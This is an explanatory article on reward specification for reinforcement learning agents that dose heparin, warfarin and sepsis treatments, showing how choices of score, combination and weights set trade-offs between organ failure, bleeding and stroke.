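# Reward specification for medical AI: combining organ failure, bleeding and stroke in one penalty

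## Background: a treatment agent, three harms and one number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from a score. The agent takes an action and then receives a number that is high if things went well and low or negative if they went badly. In medicine the actions are treatments, tests or questions to a patient, and researchers have tried the method on problems including sepsis, mechanical ventilation, sedation and blood thinners. Deciding what the number should be is called reward specification. This is difficult in medicine because one treatment can do several kinds of harm, and often lowers the risk of one while raising the risk of another, but the agent learns from a single number. A penalty is a number that counts harm, so worse results give more negative scores.

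### How an agent learns to treat

The usual mathematical framework, the Markov decision process, divides treatment into time steps. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, describe its parts in terms of intensive care. The *state* is the patient's condition at one step: age, other illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is whatever the doctor does next. It changes the probabilities of the possible next states, and these probabilities are something like a prognosis. The *reward* is the number the agent receives afterwards, positive if the patient improves and negative if the patient gets worse or stays the same.

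Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) describe a sepsis treatment agent in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Every four hours, the agent chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), which makes 25 possible actions.

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Liu and colleagues liken it to a clinical protocol, though a policy can use more detail about the individual patient than a protocol does. A policy can be a table that lists an action for every state, or a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action.

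The action that looks best now may cause trouble later. Fluid, for example, can restore blood flow to the organs today and leave the patient overloaded with fluid afterwards. For this reason the agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards over the course of treatment:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the same treatment can turn out well for one patient and badly for another, algorithms work with the expected return, the average return over many courses of treatment.

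The discount factor can change how much a harm matters, depending on when the harm happens. Suppose that the agent decides every four hours and that a stroke happens 20 steps after a decision, a little over three days later. With γ = 0.99, the stroke counts for about 82% as much as an immediate one, and with γ = 0.9, about 12%. If bleeds tend to come early and strokes late, a low discount factor reduces the penalty for strokes relative to bleeds, whatever weights the designers choose.

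### Why most clinical agents learn from old records

Most reinforcement learning in healthcare is *offline*, meaning that the agent learns from records of past treatment without trying out treatments itself. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) explains that an agent can lose thousands of board games while it learns, but cannot be allowed to lose thousands of patients. Liu and colleagues reviewed 21 intensive-care studies, 15 of which used versions of the same public database, MIMIC.

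Records of this sort have two weaknesses that no choice of penalty can fix. First, as Pei and colleagues point out, they contain only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, so the agent has to estimate what another dose would have done. Second, Zhao notes that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the record captures only in part, so a drug can look harmful because doctors reserve it for patients already in danger.

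### Two kinds of agent

A dosing agent recommends a dose from a patient's measurements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) describes an early one, which Nemati and colleagues built in 2016 for heparin, a drug that slows clotting. They used the records of 4,470 intensive care patients who had received heparin by infusion, divided the doses into six ranges, and rewarded the agent according to a laboratory test of clotting time. The reward was close to +1 when the clotting time was between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 when it was well outside that range. Simpler tools had suggested only a first dose, based on the patient's condition at one moment. *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* (2024) criticises them for not adjusting the dose as care continues. The best-known dosing agent, the AI Clinician of Komorowski and colleagues (2018), learned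 doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis, with survival at 90 days as its goal.

The other kind of agent is a language model that starts with an incomplete case, asks questions or orders tests, and then commits to an action. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained one on three tasks, and the patient in one of them is an older adult with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that can lead to clots. The agent can ask about six findings, such as earlier bleeding or a risk of falls, before it chooses no anticoagulant (the general name for drugs that slow clotting), a reduced intensity or a full one. Its score is

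R = U − 0.03 × (number of questions),

where U is the utility of the chosen action for a patient with that hidden combination of clot risk and bleeding risk. An action with a utility of 0.90 after three questions therefore earns 0.81. Murphy and Saenz set the utilities by hand and generated all the patients by computer, and they warn that the utilities are not estimates of real clinical outcomes.

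Other agents of this kind differ mostly in scale and in the decisions they make. The agent in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a working diagnosis with a level of confidence, and at each turn either requests a test or settles on a diagnosis. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained the agent in *ResidencyRL* on whole simulated consultations of up to 60 messages. An automated rater scored each consultation on six dimensions, including diagnostic accuracy and the quality of the treatment plan, and deducted points for safety failures.

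These language agents can practise freely because their patients are simulated, but the only harms in their training are those the designers wrote into the score. A dosing agent learns from what happened to real patients, though only under the treatments that doctors chose. The two kinds of agent can overlap. Pei and colleagues trained a language model to imitate the doctors in MIMIC and had it propose doses, and a separate numerical model, trained on the patients' outcomes, chose among the proposals.

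### Organ failure, major bleeding and stroke

Both kinds of agent can face a patient with sepsis. *Treatment of supraventricular arrhythmias in critical care patients with sepsis* (Tencer, Waldauf and Balik, 2026) describes sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction that arises when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. The three harms considered here are organ failure, bleeding and stroke.

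*Organ failure* means that an organ no longer does its work, as when the kidneys stop clearing waste or the lungs no longer get enough oxygen into the blood. Hospital records usually express it as a SOFA score, the sum of six organ scores. *Major bleeding* is bleeding that endangers life or an organ, such as a bleed inside the skull or a heavy bleed in the gut that calls for a transfusion. A *stroke* is sudden damage to the brain from a failure of its blood supply. Some strokes are bleeds, so the two categories can overlap. In the example below, stroke means one caused by a clot, and a bleed in the brain counts as major bleeding.

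Atrial fibrillation links sepsis to stroke. In this disorder, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting properly, so blood lingers in them and can form a clot that travels to the brain. According to Tencer and colleagues, new atrial fibrillation appears in roughly 8% to 46% of critically ill patients with sepsis, depending on the patients and how closely staff monitor them.

Heparin lowers the risk of clots. *Heparin in sepsis* explains that it binds to antithrombin, a protein in the blood, and through it inhibits thrombin and factor Xa, two proteins that drive clotting. The body also needs clotting to seal damaged vessels, so more heparin leads to fewer clots but more bleeding. The margin between too little and too much is narrow.

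It is much less clear whether heparin also protects the organs. The trial protocol *Efficacy and safety of heparin for sepsis-induced disseminated intravascular coagulation (HepSIC)* gives the rationale that tiny clots form in small vessels during sepsis and, together with inflammation and damage to the vessel walls, contribute to organ dysfunction. *Heparin in sepsis* cites a study of 79 patients in which low doses were associated with less kidney failure. But *Anticoagulants beyond coagulation* describes the HETRASE trial, which randomly assigned 319 patients with sepsis to heparin or placebo and found no improvement in multiple organ dysfunction. That trial used a fixed dose, so it did not test the effect of adjusting the dose to the patient's clotting time. In *Early systemic heparin exposure is associated with lower mortality*, an observational study of septic shock, patients who got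 heparin early died less often and had fewer clots, but had more bleeding and kidney dysfunction.

### The example patient

In this example, an intensive-care patient has sepsis and new atrial fibrillation, and the options are no heparin, a reduced dose or a full dose. The probabilities in the table are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Each one is the chance that the harm happens at some point during the stay.

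| Option | Organ failure | Major bleeding | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heparin | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Reduced dose | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Full dose | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

No option is best on all three harms. The full dose has the lowest risk of organ failure and of stroke, and the highest risk of bleeding. No heparin is the reverse. The reduced dose is best on nothing, yet neither of the others beats it outright. In 1,000 such patients, going from no heparin to the reduced dose would prevent 20 cases of organ failure and 25 strokes and cause 30 major bleeds. Going on to the full dose would prevent another 10 cases of organ failure and 15 strokes, at the cost of 50 more bleeds. All three options are *Pareto-optimal*: from any of them, a patient can do better on one harm only by doing worse on another. (One patient can suffer more than one of the harms, so a row does not add up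 to the chance of being harmed at all.)

The table is not a guide to treatment. Its bleeding rates are close to published ones. In *The quandary of anticoagulation for sepsis patients with new-onset atrial fibrillation*, Teixeira and Tonietto (2025) cite one study with 5% bleeding under intravenous heparin and another with 9% under full anticoagulation. But the table's stroke rate without heparin is too high. *Treatment strategies for new onset atrial fibrillation* reports strokes in 1.9% of hospital patients with sepsis and new atrial fibrillation, and *Sepsis-induced Atrial Fibrillation* puts the figure as high as 2.6%. Heparin's benefit is also less certain than the table implies. In the large retrospective study behind the 1.9% figure, patients who got anticoagulants by injection or infusion had strokes about as often as similar patients who did not, although with so few strokes the study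 may have been too small to detect a difference. Teixeira and Tonietto found no randomised trials to settle the question and conclude that current evidence does not support routine anticoagulation for atrial fibrillation during sepsis.

They also cite a result that shows how past records can mislead an offline agent. Among people who had left hospital after sepsis with new atrial fibrillation, 5.69% of those who took oral anticoagulants had a stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack within a year, against 2.32% of those who did not, even after statistical adjustment. Anticoagulants are meant to prevent such strokes, so doctors probably prescribed them to people whose risk was higher in ways that the adjustment missed. An agent that treated the association as causal would learn to withhold the drug to prevent strokes, however sensibly its designers had set the penalty.

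### Why the algorithm wants one number

Now suppose that the probabilities were right and that an agent had to choose. Many algorithms keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. They improve the estimate by moving it towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The word "max" is where the trouble starts. Among three numbers there is always a largest (or a tie). Among three rows of a table, each with three entries, there may be none, and the heparin table has none. Other algorithms skip this step and adjust the policy directly so as to raise the average return, but they too need one quantity to raise.

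*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the more general point that a single reward gives a *total order* over policies, which means that of any two policies, one is better or they are equal. With a separate reward for each harm, many pairs of policies have no order until the designer adds either a function that merges the rewards or a ranking of the harms by priority. A common choice, used in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is to multiply each reward by a weight and add up the results.

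The weighted sum has a theoretical argument in its favour as well as convenience. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that an ordinary reward, one that depends only on what happens at each step, can reproduce a ranking of policies on several objectives only if that ranking comes from a linear weighting. Such a reward therefore cannot, in general, express the goal of making strokes as rare as possible and only then reducing bleeding, or rank policies by how many of three safety limits they meet. The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, so a single reward may still pick out the same best policy. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) draws the stronger conclusion that agents should keep several rewards separate, partly because they could then adapt when the user's preferences change. The need for a single number thus comes from the standard algorithms rather than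 from medicine.

### Three decisions inside a penalty

A designer who uses one number makes three decisions. The first is what to measure. The designer must decide whether a stroke that leaves a weak hand counts the same as one that leaves a person unable to speak, and whether "bleeding" means an actual bleed or a clotting time that makes a bleed likely. The second is how to combine the measurements. The penalty can add them up, or it can count a patient as harmed once if any of the three harms occurs. The third is how to weight them, which for the heparin patient means deciding how many major bleeds are as bad as one stroke. Zhao observes that such weights embed judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs, and hospital data alone will not supply those judgements.

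A designer can easily make all three decisions at once without noticing. Murphy and Saenz give their anticoagulation agent one utility for each combination of hidden patient type and action. One of these utilities is for full treatment of a patient at high risk of both clots and bleeding. A doctor who thinks that number is too high cannot tell from it whether the disagreement is about how often such a patient bleeds or about how bad a bleed is.

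## How each harm is turned into a number

A designer has to measure each harm before weighing a bleed against a stroke, and an agent learns more easily if that measurement is available at every step of treatment. Intensive care has such a measurement for organ failure but mostly lacks one for bleeding and stroke, so the designers of anticoagulation agents have used laboratory tests instead.

### Organ failure and the SOFA score

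According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, a working group of European intensive-care specialists drew up the sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA) score at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996. It rates each of six organ systems from 0 points (normal) to 4 (worst).

| Organ system | Measurement | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
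| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in (mmHg) | below 400 | below 300 | below 200, with breathing support | below 100, with breathing support |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | below 150 | below 100 | below 50 | below 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12 or more |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure, and doses of supporting drugs (µg/kg/min) | pressure below 70 mmHg | dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine | dopamine above 5, or adrenaline or noradrenaline up to 0.1 | dopamine above 15, or adrenaline or noradrenaline above 0.1 |
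| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert, 3 is no response) | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | below 6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL), or urine output | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or under 500 ml a day | 5.0 or more, or under 200 ml a day |

Platelets are the blood cells that begin a clot. Bilirubin and creatinine are waste products that build up in the blood when the liver and the kidneys, respectively, stop clearing them.

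*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) revised the score using a panel of 60 experts and the records of 3.34 million intensive-care patients in nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and the range from 0 to 24. The oxygen limits for the lungs are now 300, 225, 150 and 75, and the bilirubin limits are 1.2, 3, 6 and 12 mg/dL. To score the circulation, doctors add the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline. A total of up to 0.2 µg/kg/min gives 2 points, up to 0.4 gives 3, and more than that gives 4. A patient who needs drugs for delirium now gets a point for the brain. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) adds that the kidney score now accounts for dialysis, and that the limits for creatinine and platelets have changed.

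The circulation row of the original SOFA score was out of date. *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?* explains that doctors have replaced low-dose dopamine with drugs such as noradrenaline and vasopressin. As a result, only 0.9% of patients qualified for 2 points under the old rules, compared with 8.9% under SOFA-2.

SOFA-2 predicts death only slightly better than the original SOFA score. In pairs of one patient who died in intensive care and one who survived, the patient who died had the higher score about 79% of the time with SOFA-2 and about 77% with the original. Individual patients' scores changed much more. In a large American database, 49% of patients kept the same total, 40% got a lower one (typically by 3 points) and 11% got a higher one (typically by 2). An agent trained on such records could therefore receive different rewards for the same care, depending on which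 version its designers used.

### Why the score is awkward as a reward

Lobo and colleagues point out that the original score was designed to describe organ dysfunction, not to predict outcomes. A reward has to do more than describe or predict. Designers commonly reward the fall in the score from one time step to the next, so each point has to represent some benefit or harm caused by treatment.

One problem is that the score moves in steps. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who built a heparin agent on a modified SOFA score, illustrate this with platelets. Counts of 149 and 102 both give 1 point and a count of 99 gives 2, so the agent is penalized a full point for a drop from 102 to 99 but not at all for a drop from 149 to 102. The score also stops rising at the top of the scale. Under the original rules, a patient on noradrenaline at 0.15 µg/kg/min already has the maximum of 4 points, and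 needing ten times that dose adds none.

The score also gives each organ equal weight. A rise in bilirubin from 1.1 to 1.2 mg/dL, which a patient would not notice, counts as much as a change from full alertness to confusion. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, however, found that the brain score predicted death better than any other component.

A reward based on the change in SOFA-2 score gives the same penalty for each added point, even though a point corresponds to a larger increase in the risk of death for a patient already at high risk. In Ranzani and colleagues' data, each extra point was associated with about 1.38 times the odds of dying in intensive care. At that ratio, one more point raises a 2% risk of death to 2.7% and a 30% risk to 37%.

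The most serious problem for a treatment agent is that some treatments change the score directly. A patient with a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg who is getting no drugs for it has 1 point for circulation. If a doctor starts noradrenaline at 0.05 µg/kg/min and the pressure rises to a healthy 75, the patient has 3 points under the original rules, so the reward for correcting the blood pressure is −2. If the doctor then stops the drug and the pressure falls back to 65, the reward is +2. An agent that chooses vasopressor doses could learn from these rewards to withhold the drugs.

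The rule makes sense as a description of illness, because a patient who needs noradrenaline to maintain a pressure of 75 is sicker than one who does not. But a reward should distinguish between needing a treatment and receiving it. SOFA-2 reduces the penalty in this example from 2 points to 1, although it also adds treatments that can raise the score, including dialysis, delirium drugs and machines that add oxygen to the blood outside the body.

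Measurement timing also causes problems. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* calculated the score in the usual way, from the worst values in a 24-hour period. Many sepsis agents act every four hours, but a laboratory may measure bilirubin only once a day. The liver score then stays flat for several steps and jumps when the next result arrives, and the agent attributes the change to whichever dose came just before.

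Missing values also need a rule. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* notes that the new score lets doctors sometimes assume that a missing coma score is normal. For sedated patients, researchers often carry forward the last coma score from before sedation. Under either rule, a stroke during sedation may not affect the score until the patient wakes up.

### Scales for bleeding and stroke

Clinical trials have scales for the other two harms, bleeding and stroke. The International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis (ISTH) counts a bleed as major if it kills the patient, causes symptoms in a critical place such as the skull or spine, lowers haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) by at least 2 g/dL, or leads to a transfusion of two or more units of blood. Less serious bleeds are classed as "clinically relevant non-major" or minor.

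For stroke, the usual measure is the modified Rankin scale, which grades how disabled a person is afterwards:

- 0: no symptoms
- 1: symptoms that do not limit usual activities
- 2: slight disability
- 3: needs some help, but can walk alone
- 4: cannot walk or attend to bodily needs without help
- 5: bedridden and in need of constant care
- 6: dead

A designer could set a different penalty for each Rankin grade. The ISTH definition of major bleeding is coarser, since it covers both a fatal brain bleed and a bleed that requires two units of blood. It also depends partly on treatment, because a doctor who transfuses early can cause a lesser bleed to be classified as major.

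Hospital records rarely contain these grades, which is the bigger obstacle. Trial staff usually score patients on the Rankin scale about three months after a stroke, long after they have left intensive care. Databases such as MIMIC have diagnosis codes, but hospitals assign these to the whole admission for billing, so a code for stroke does not show whether the stroke came before or after the heparin.

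Records of even easily counted events can be unreliable. In the baseline table of Liu and colleagues, 47.5% of patients from MIMIC-IV had received blood products, compared with 1.1% of those from eICU, a database that covers many American hospitals. Incomplete recording is a more likely explanation for most of this gap than the real differences in how readily hospitals transfuse.

The events are also rare. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) pooled records of patients on warfarin from four large trials. Each trial recorded 0.8 to 1.7 ischaemic strokes (strokes from a blocked vessel) and 3.1 to 3.6 major bleeds per 100 patient-years. The data contained 892,333 doses, each paired with the blood test that followed it. A rough calculation gives about 500 ischaemic strokes, or one for every 1,700 dosing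 decisions. An agent penalised only when a stroke occurred would have very few examples to learn from, and little evidence of which of the many earlier doses had contributed.

### Heparin and clotting time

A blood test called the activated partial thromboplastin time, or aPTT, avoids both problems. It measures how many seconds a blood sample takes to clot after a laboratory triggers clotting. The result is usually around 30 seconds without heparin and longer with it. Staff repeat the test 4 to 6 hours after a change of dose. A short time suggests a risk of clots, and a long time suggests a risk of bleeding.

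In 2016, Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford, in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, turned this test into the reward for the heparin agent described earlier:

r = 2 / (1 + e^−(aPTT − 60)) − 2 / (1 + e^−(aPTT − 100)) − 1

Each fraction rises steeply from 0 to 2 as the aPTT passes its limit. At 80 seconds the first fraction is about 2 and the second about 0, so the reward is about 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. At exactly 60 or 100 seconds the reward is 0. Five seconds outside that range it is already −0.99, and it cannot go below −1. The reward is therefore almost the same at 105 seconds as at 180, although 180 is much more worrying.

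In a figure, Nemati and colleagues label the area above the range "bleeding zone" and the area below it "stroke zone". The reward thus covers two of the three harms through one measurement. It penalizes an hour with too much heparin as much as an hour with too little because the formula is symmetric, not because evidence shows that the two errors do equal harm.

The formula also builds in the decision to give heparin. Without heparin, most patients have an aPTT well below 60 seconds, so giving none earns about −1 at every step. In the example from the previous section, an agent with this reward would have to reject "no heparin", however likely the patient was to bleed. Nemati and colleagues write that a dosing tool should help doctors reach their chosen range, not choose it for them. That is reasonable if the doctors have already decided on full-dose heparin, but in sepsis that decision is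 often the difficult one.

Sepsis also complicates the measurement because it can use up the proteins that blood needs to clot, which lengthens the aPTT even without heparin. A result of 70 seconds may then mean that the dose is right, or that the patient's own clotting is failing.

Nemati and colleagues tested the agent by comparing its recommended doses with those doctors had given. Total reward was highest for patients whose doses were closest to the recommendations, so agreement with the agent was associated with better clotting times. It remained unclear whether agreement was also associated with fewer bleeds or strokes, and the data covered at most 48 hours per patient, which is too short to capture many of these events.

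Lin and colleagues later compared how far doctors' heparin doses differed from an agent's recommendations with the number of clotting and bleeding complications, as described in a 2020 review by Liu and colleagues. After adjusting for age, weight, SOFA score and any history of clots or bleeds, Lin and colleagues found fewer complications when doctors' doses were closer to the agent's recommendations.

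Designers have kept using the 2016 formula. *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* lists strokes and excessive bleeding among the dangers of a wrong dose, but uses the same reward, which it describes as widely used.

### Warfarin and time in range

Warfarin is a tablet that people with atrial fibrillation may take for years. Doctors check its effect with the international normalised ratio (INR), which compares the patient's clotting time with a normal one. The INR is about 1 without the drug, and the usual target is 2 to 3.

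Petch and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 1 for each day in the target INR range and 0 for each day outside it. Patients are not tested every day, so the researchers estimated the INR between tests by drawing a straight line from one result to the next. At each visit the agent chose among seven options, from cutting the dose by more than 20% to raising it by more than 20%. Strokes and bleeds carried no separate penalty, but the researchers split a patient's record wherever one occurred.

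As with the aPTT formula, the reward is flat outside the range. INRs of 3.1 and 8 both give a reward of 0, though the risk of bleeding is far higher at 8. This may be one reason the agent recommended such large dose changes. When the INR was below 1.5, it recommended a change of more than 20% in 63% of cases, whereas doctors raised the dose by that much in 36%.

The study is most useful for its test against clinical events. Petch and colleagues trained the agent on 22,502 patients from three trials and tested it on 5,730 patients from a fourth, RE-LY, who attended 903 clinics in 44 countries. They measured how closely each clinic's doses matched the agent's recommendations, then checked whether patients at clinics with closer agreement did better, adjusting for differences between patients, clinics and countries.

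Each 10% increase in agreement was associated with 6.78 percentage points more time in range and an 11% lower rate of a combined outcome of stroke, major haemorrhage or systemic embolism (a clot that blocks an artery elsewhere in the body). The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events, was 0.89. The results section gives the 95% confidence interval as 0.81 to 0.98, but the abstract gives the upper end as 1.00.

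Clinics that dose warfarin well may also provide better care in general. The researchers checked this in RE-LY patients at the same clinics who took dabigatran, an anticoagulant that doctors do not adjust by INR. If better general care explained the result, these patients should also have done better. Their hazard ratio was 0.96 (interval 0.90 to 1.02), which shows no clear association. Good warfarin dosing is therefore the more likely explanation, but the two groups' intervals overlap, so better general care could still account for part of the effect.

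The result supports the INR range more than this agent. A simple set of dosing rules, such as raising the dose by 10% if the INR is between 1.5 and 2, did almost as well, with a hazard ratio of 0.90. The combined outcome also does not show how each harm changed. In RE-LY, patients on warfarin had 3.09 major bleeds and 0.85 ischaemic strokes per 100 patient-years, so the total could fall mainly because bleeds became rarer, even if strokes did not.

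### A heparin agent rewarded for organ recovery

The agent that Liu and colleagues published in December 2025 (a different group from the authors of the 2020 review) also doses heparin, but its reward leaves out clotting time and measures organ failure instead. The patients had sepsis after surgery, and their records came from MIMIC-IV and eICU. Every four hours the agent chooses one of five dose ranges, from no heparin to more than 3.5 units per kilogram per hour. The reward is the fall in the organ score over one step:

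r = score now − score at the next step

If the patient dies, the reward for the step before death is −15 instead. If the patient survives and rewards are not discounted, the rewards over the whole stay add up to the first score minus the last.

Liu and colleagues tried this reward with the ordinary SOFA score and with a smoothed version, which they call cxSOFA. The smoothed version replaces most of the steps with curves. For a platelet count of p thousand per microlitre, the clotting score is

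max(0, 4 − 0.0573p + 0.0004075p² − 0.000001367p³).

This gives about 0 points for a count of 149, 0.94 for 102 and 0.99 for 99. The drop from 149 to 102 now adds almost a full point and the drop from 102 to 99 only 0.05, which removes the oddity in the original. However, smoothing does not stop treatments from changing the score. The circulation formula still includes the doses of four drugs, and any amount of dobutamine still counts as 2 points.

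Neither version has a term for bleeding or stroke. A fatal bleed or stroke incurs a 15-point penalty because the patient dies. A nonfatal one counts only to the extent that it changes one of the six organ scores.

A stroke that lowers the Glasgow Coma Scale from 15 to 13 raises cxSOFA by about 1 point. But the scale is based on a patient's best movement, so someone who can no longer move one arm can still score 15 if they obey commands with the other. A stroke like that may add nothing to the agent's penalty, even if the disability is permanent.

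Bleeding is also hard to detect from the score. A heavy bleed can raise the score by lowering blood pressure, damaging the kidneys or reducing the platelet count, but the score does not include haemoglobin, the most direct laboratory sign of blood loss. If doctors transfuse platelets to treat a bleed, the platelet count rises, the clotting score improves and the agent may receive a reward.

The agent also lacks the information it would need to avoid these harms. Its description of the patient contains only the organ scores, with no aPTT, haemoglobin or record of atrial fibrillation. The dose ranges are coarse as well. Doctors commonly start heparin at 18 units per kilogram per hour to treat an existing clot, so the agent's highest range, anything above 3.5, includes both modest and full doses, which carry very different risks of bleeding.

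In the example table, the full dose has the lowest risk of organ failure. A reward for organ recovery would therefore favour it over no heparin, even though it causes 80 more major bleeds per 1,000 patients. Those bleeds would affect the reward only to the extent that they led to death or worse organ scores.

Liu and colleagues report that their best agent reduced mortality from 1.83% to 0.74% and shortened the average hospital stay from 11.11 to 9.42 days. These figures are comparisons within old records, since the agent treated no patients. The 1.83% is mortality under the doctors' actual treatment. The 0.74% is mortality in the courses of treatment that followed the agent, meaning that the doctors' dose fell in its recommended range more than 70% of the time. With the same learning algorithm and the ordinary SOFA score as the reward, mortality was 1.17%.

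This comparison cannot show that following the agent would have saved lives. Liu and colleagues describe no adjustment for how ill the patients were, and patients who did well may simply have received the sort of steady dose that the agent tended to recommend. The method could also exclude bleeding patients from the agent's results. Doctors normally stop heparin when a patient starts to bleed, but the agent has no measure of bleeding and may keep recommending the drug. That course of treatment may then no longer count as one that followed the agent, and the remaining courses would have a lower death rate partly because many patients who bled had been excluded.

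The mortality figures also seem inconsistent with the study's own description of its patients. The baseline table gives a 90-day mortality of 22.5% for the MIMIC-IV patients and 14.7% for those from eICU, many times higher than 1.83%. Deaths after discharge may explain part of the difference. The researchers also cut very long records into segments, which may have lowered the 1.83% figure because one patient who died could contribute several segments that ended in survival. Liu and colleagues do not reconcile the figures. The percentages in the table also imply about 560 patients from MIMIC-IV, while the text gives 3,879 who had abdominal surgery.

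Liu and colleagues propose a second test that does not depend on deaths. It labels a past course of treatment "good" if the organ score held steady or improved in a large enough share of its steps, then measures whether the agent's doses resemble those in good courses more than those in bad ones. But this test uses the same score as the reward. A patient could have a disabling stroke during a "good" course, and an agent that recommended the same doses would get credit for matching that course. They call for prospective evaluation at many hospitals to establish whether the agent is safe and effective.

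## How the harms are combined, and the exchange rates that result

The reward for Liu and colleagues' heparin agent has no term for bleeding or stroke, so each effectively has a weight of zero. A designer who wants all three harms to count must choose a formula that combines them. Every such formula sets an exchange rate, which is how much of one harm the agent will accept to avoid one unit of another. Papers seldom state these rates, but readers can usually work them out.

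### The weighted sum

The simplest formula is the weighted sum described earlier:

total = w₁ × (risk of organ failure) + w₂ × (risk of major bleeding) + w₃ × (risk of stroke)

The reward is the negative of this total, so the agent chooses the option with the lowest total. The table below applies three sets of weights to the example patient with sepsis and atrial fibrillation.

| Weights (organ failure, bleeding, stroke) | No heparin | Reduced dose | Full dose | Choice |
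|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.380 | 0.365 | 0.390 | Reduced dose |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.430 | Full dose |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.400 | 0.415 | 0.490 | No heparin |

With equal weights, the reduced dose has the lowest penalty, at 0.28 + 0.05 + 0.035 = 0.365. If a stroke counts three times as much as the other harms, the full dose has the lowest, at 0.430 against 0.435 for the reduced dose. If only a bleed counts double, no heparin has the lowest, at 0.400. The patient and the risks are the same in every row, and none of the three sets of weights is absurd.

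Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice, since multiplying all three by ten leaves the order of the options unchanged. In the second row, the agent will accept up to three extra bleeds to prevent one stroke. Per 1,000 patients, the full dose causes 50 more bleeds than the reduced dose and prevents 10 cases of organ failure and 15 strokes. At a stroke weight of 3, the prevented harm is equivalent to 10 + 3 × 15 = 55 bleeds, which slightly outweighs the 50 extra bleeds, so the agent chooses the full dose. At equal weights, the prevented harm is equivalent to only 25 bleeds, and the agent chooses the reduced dose.

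If the other two weights stay at 1, the reduced dose remains the best choice until the stroke weight falls below 0.4 or rises above about 2.7. Two doctors who consider a stroke 1.5 and 2.5 times as bad as a bleed would therefore choose the same dose for this patient. The range for the bleeding weight is narrower, from 0.5 to 1.5.

Different mixes of harm can also produce the same total. Suppose a fourth option carried risks of 0.30 for organ failure, 0.02 for bleeding and 0.045 for stroke. With equal weights its total is 0.365, the same as the reduced dose. But per 100 patients it would mean two more organ failures, three fewer bleeds and one more stroke than the reduced dose. The agent ranks the two options equally, although a patient who dreads a stroke might strongly prefer the reduced dose.

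Some published rewards make the exchange rate easy to find. *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning* trains an agent on a simulated tumour, and the agent chooses a radiation dose of 1 to 4 gray each day. Its reward is

r = −d/400 + (c − 5h)/100,000,

where d is the dose, c the number of cancer cells killed and h the number of healthy cells killed. One healthy cell counts as much as five cancer cells, and each extra gray must kill at least 250 cancer cells to pay for itself, even if it harms no healthy tissue. A radiation oncologist can argue with those two numbers. It is harder to argue with most of the rewards for sepsis, where the same kind of information is spread over several terms and a rule for the end of the record.

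### One reward at the end

The AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis agent described earlier, avoided the question of how to weigh one harm against another. It received +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis and −100 if not, and nothing in between. If p is the probability of death and rewards are not discounted, the expected return is

100 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 100 − 200p.

Each additional percentage point of mortality therefore lowers the expected reward by 2 points. The number 100 is arbitrary, because with only two possible outcomes, any reward that is higher for survival than for death ranks treatments by their mortality.

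The drawback is that everything other than death has a weight of zero, so bleeding, stroke and organ failure count only when they are fatal. A patient who survives 90 days after a stroke that left them unable to speak earns the same +100 as one who went home well.

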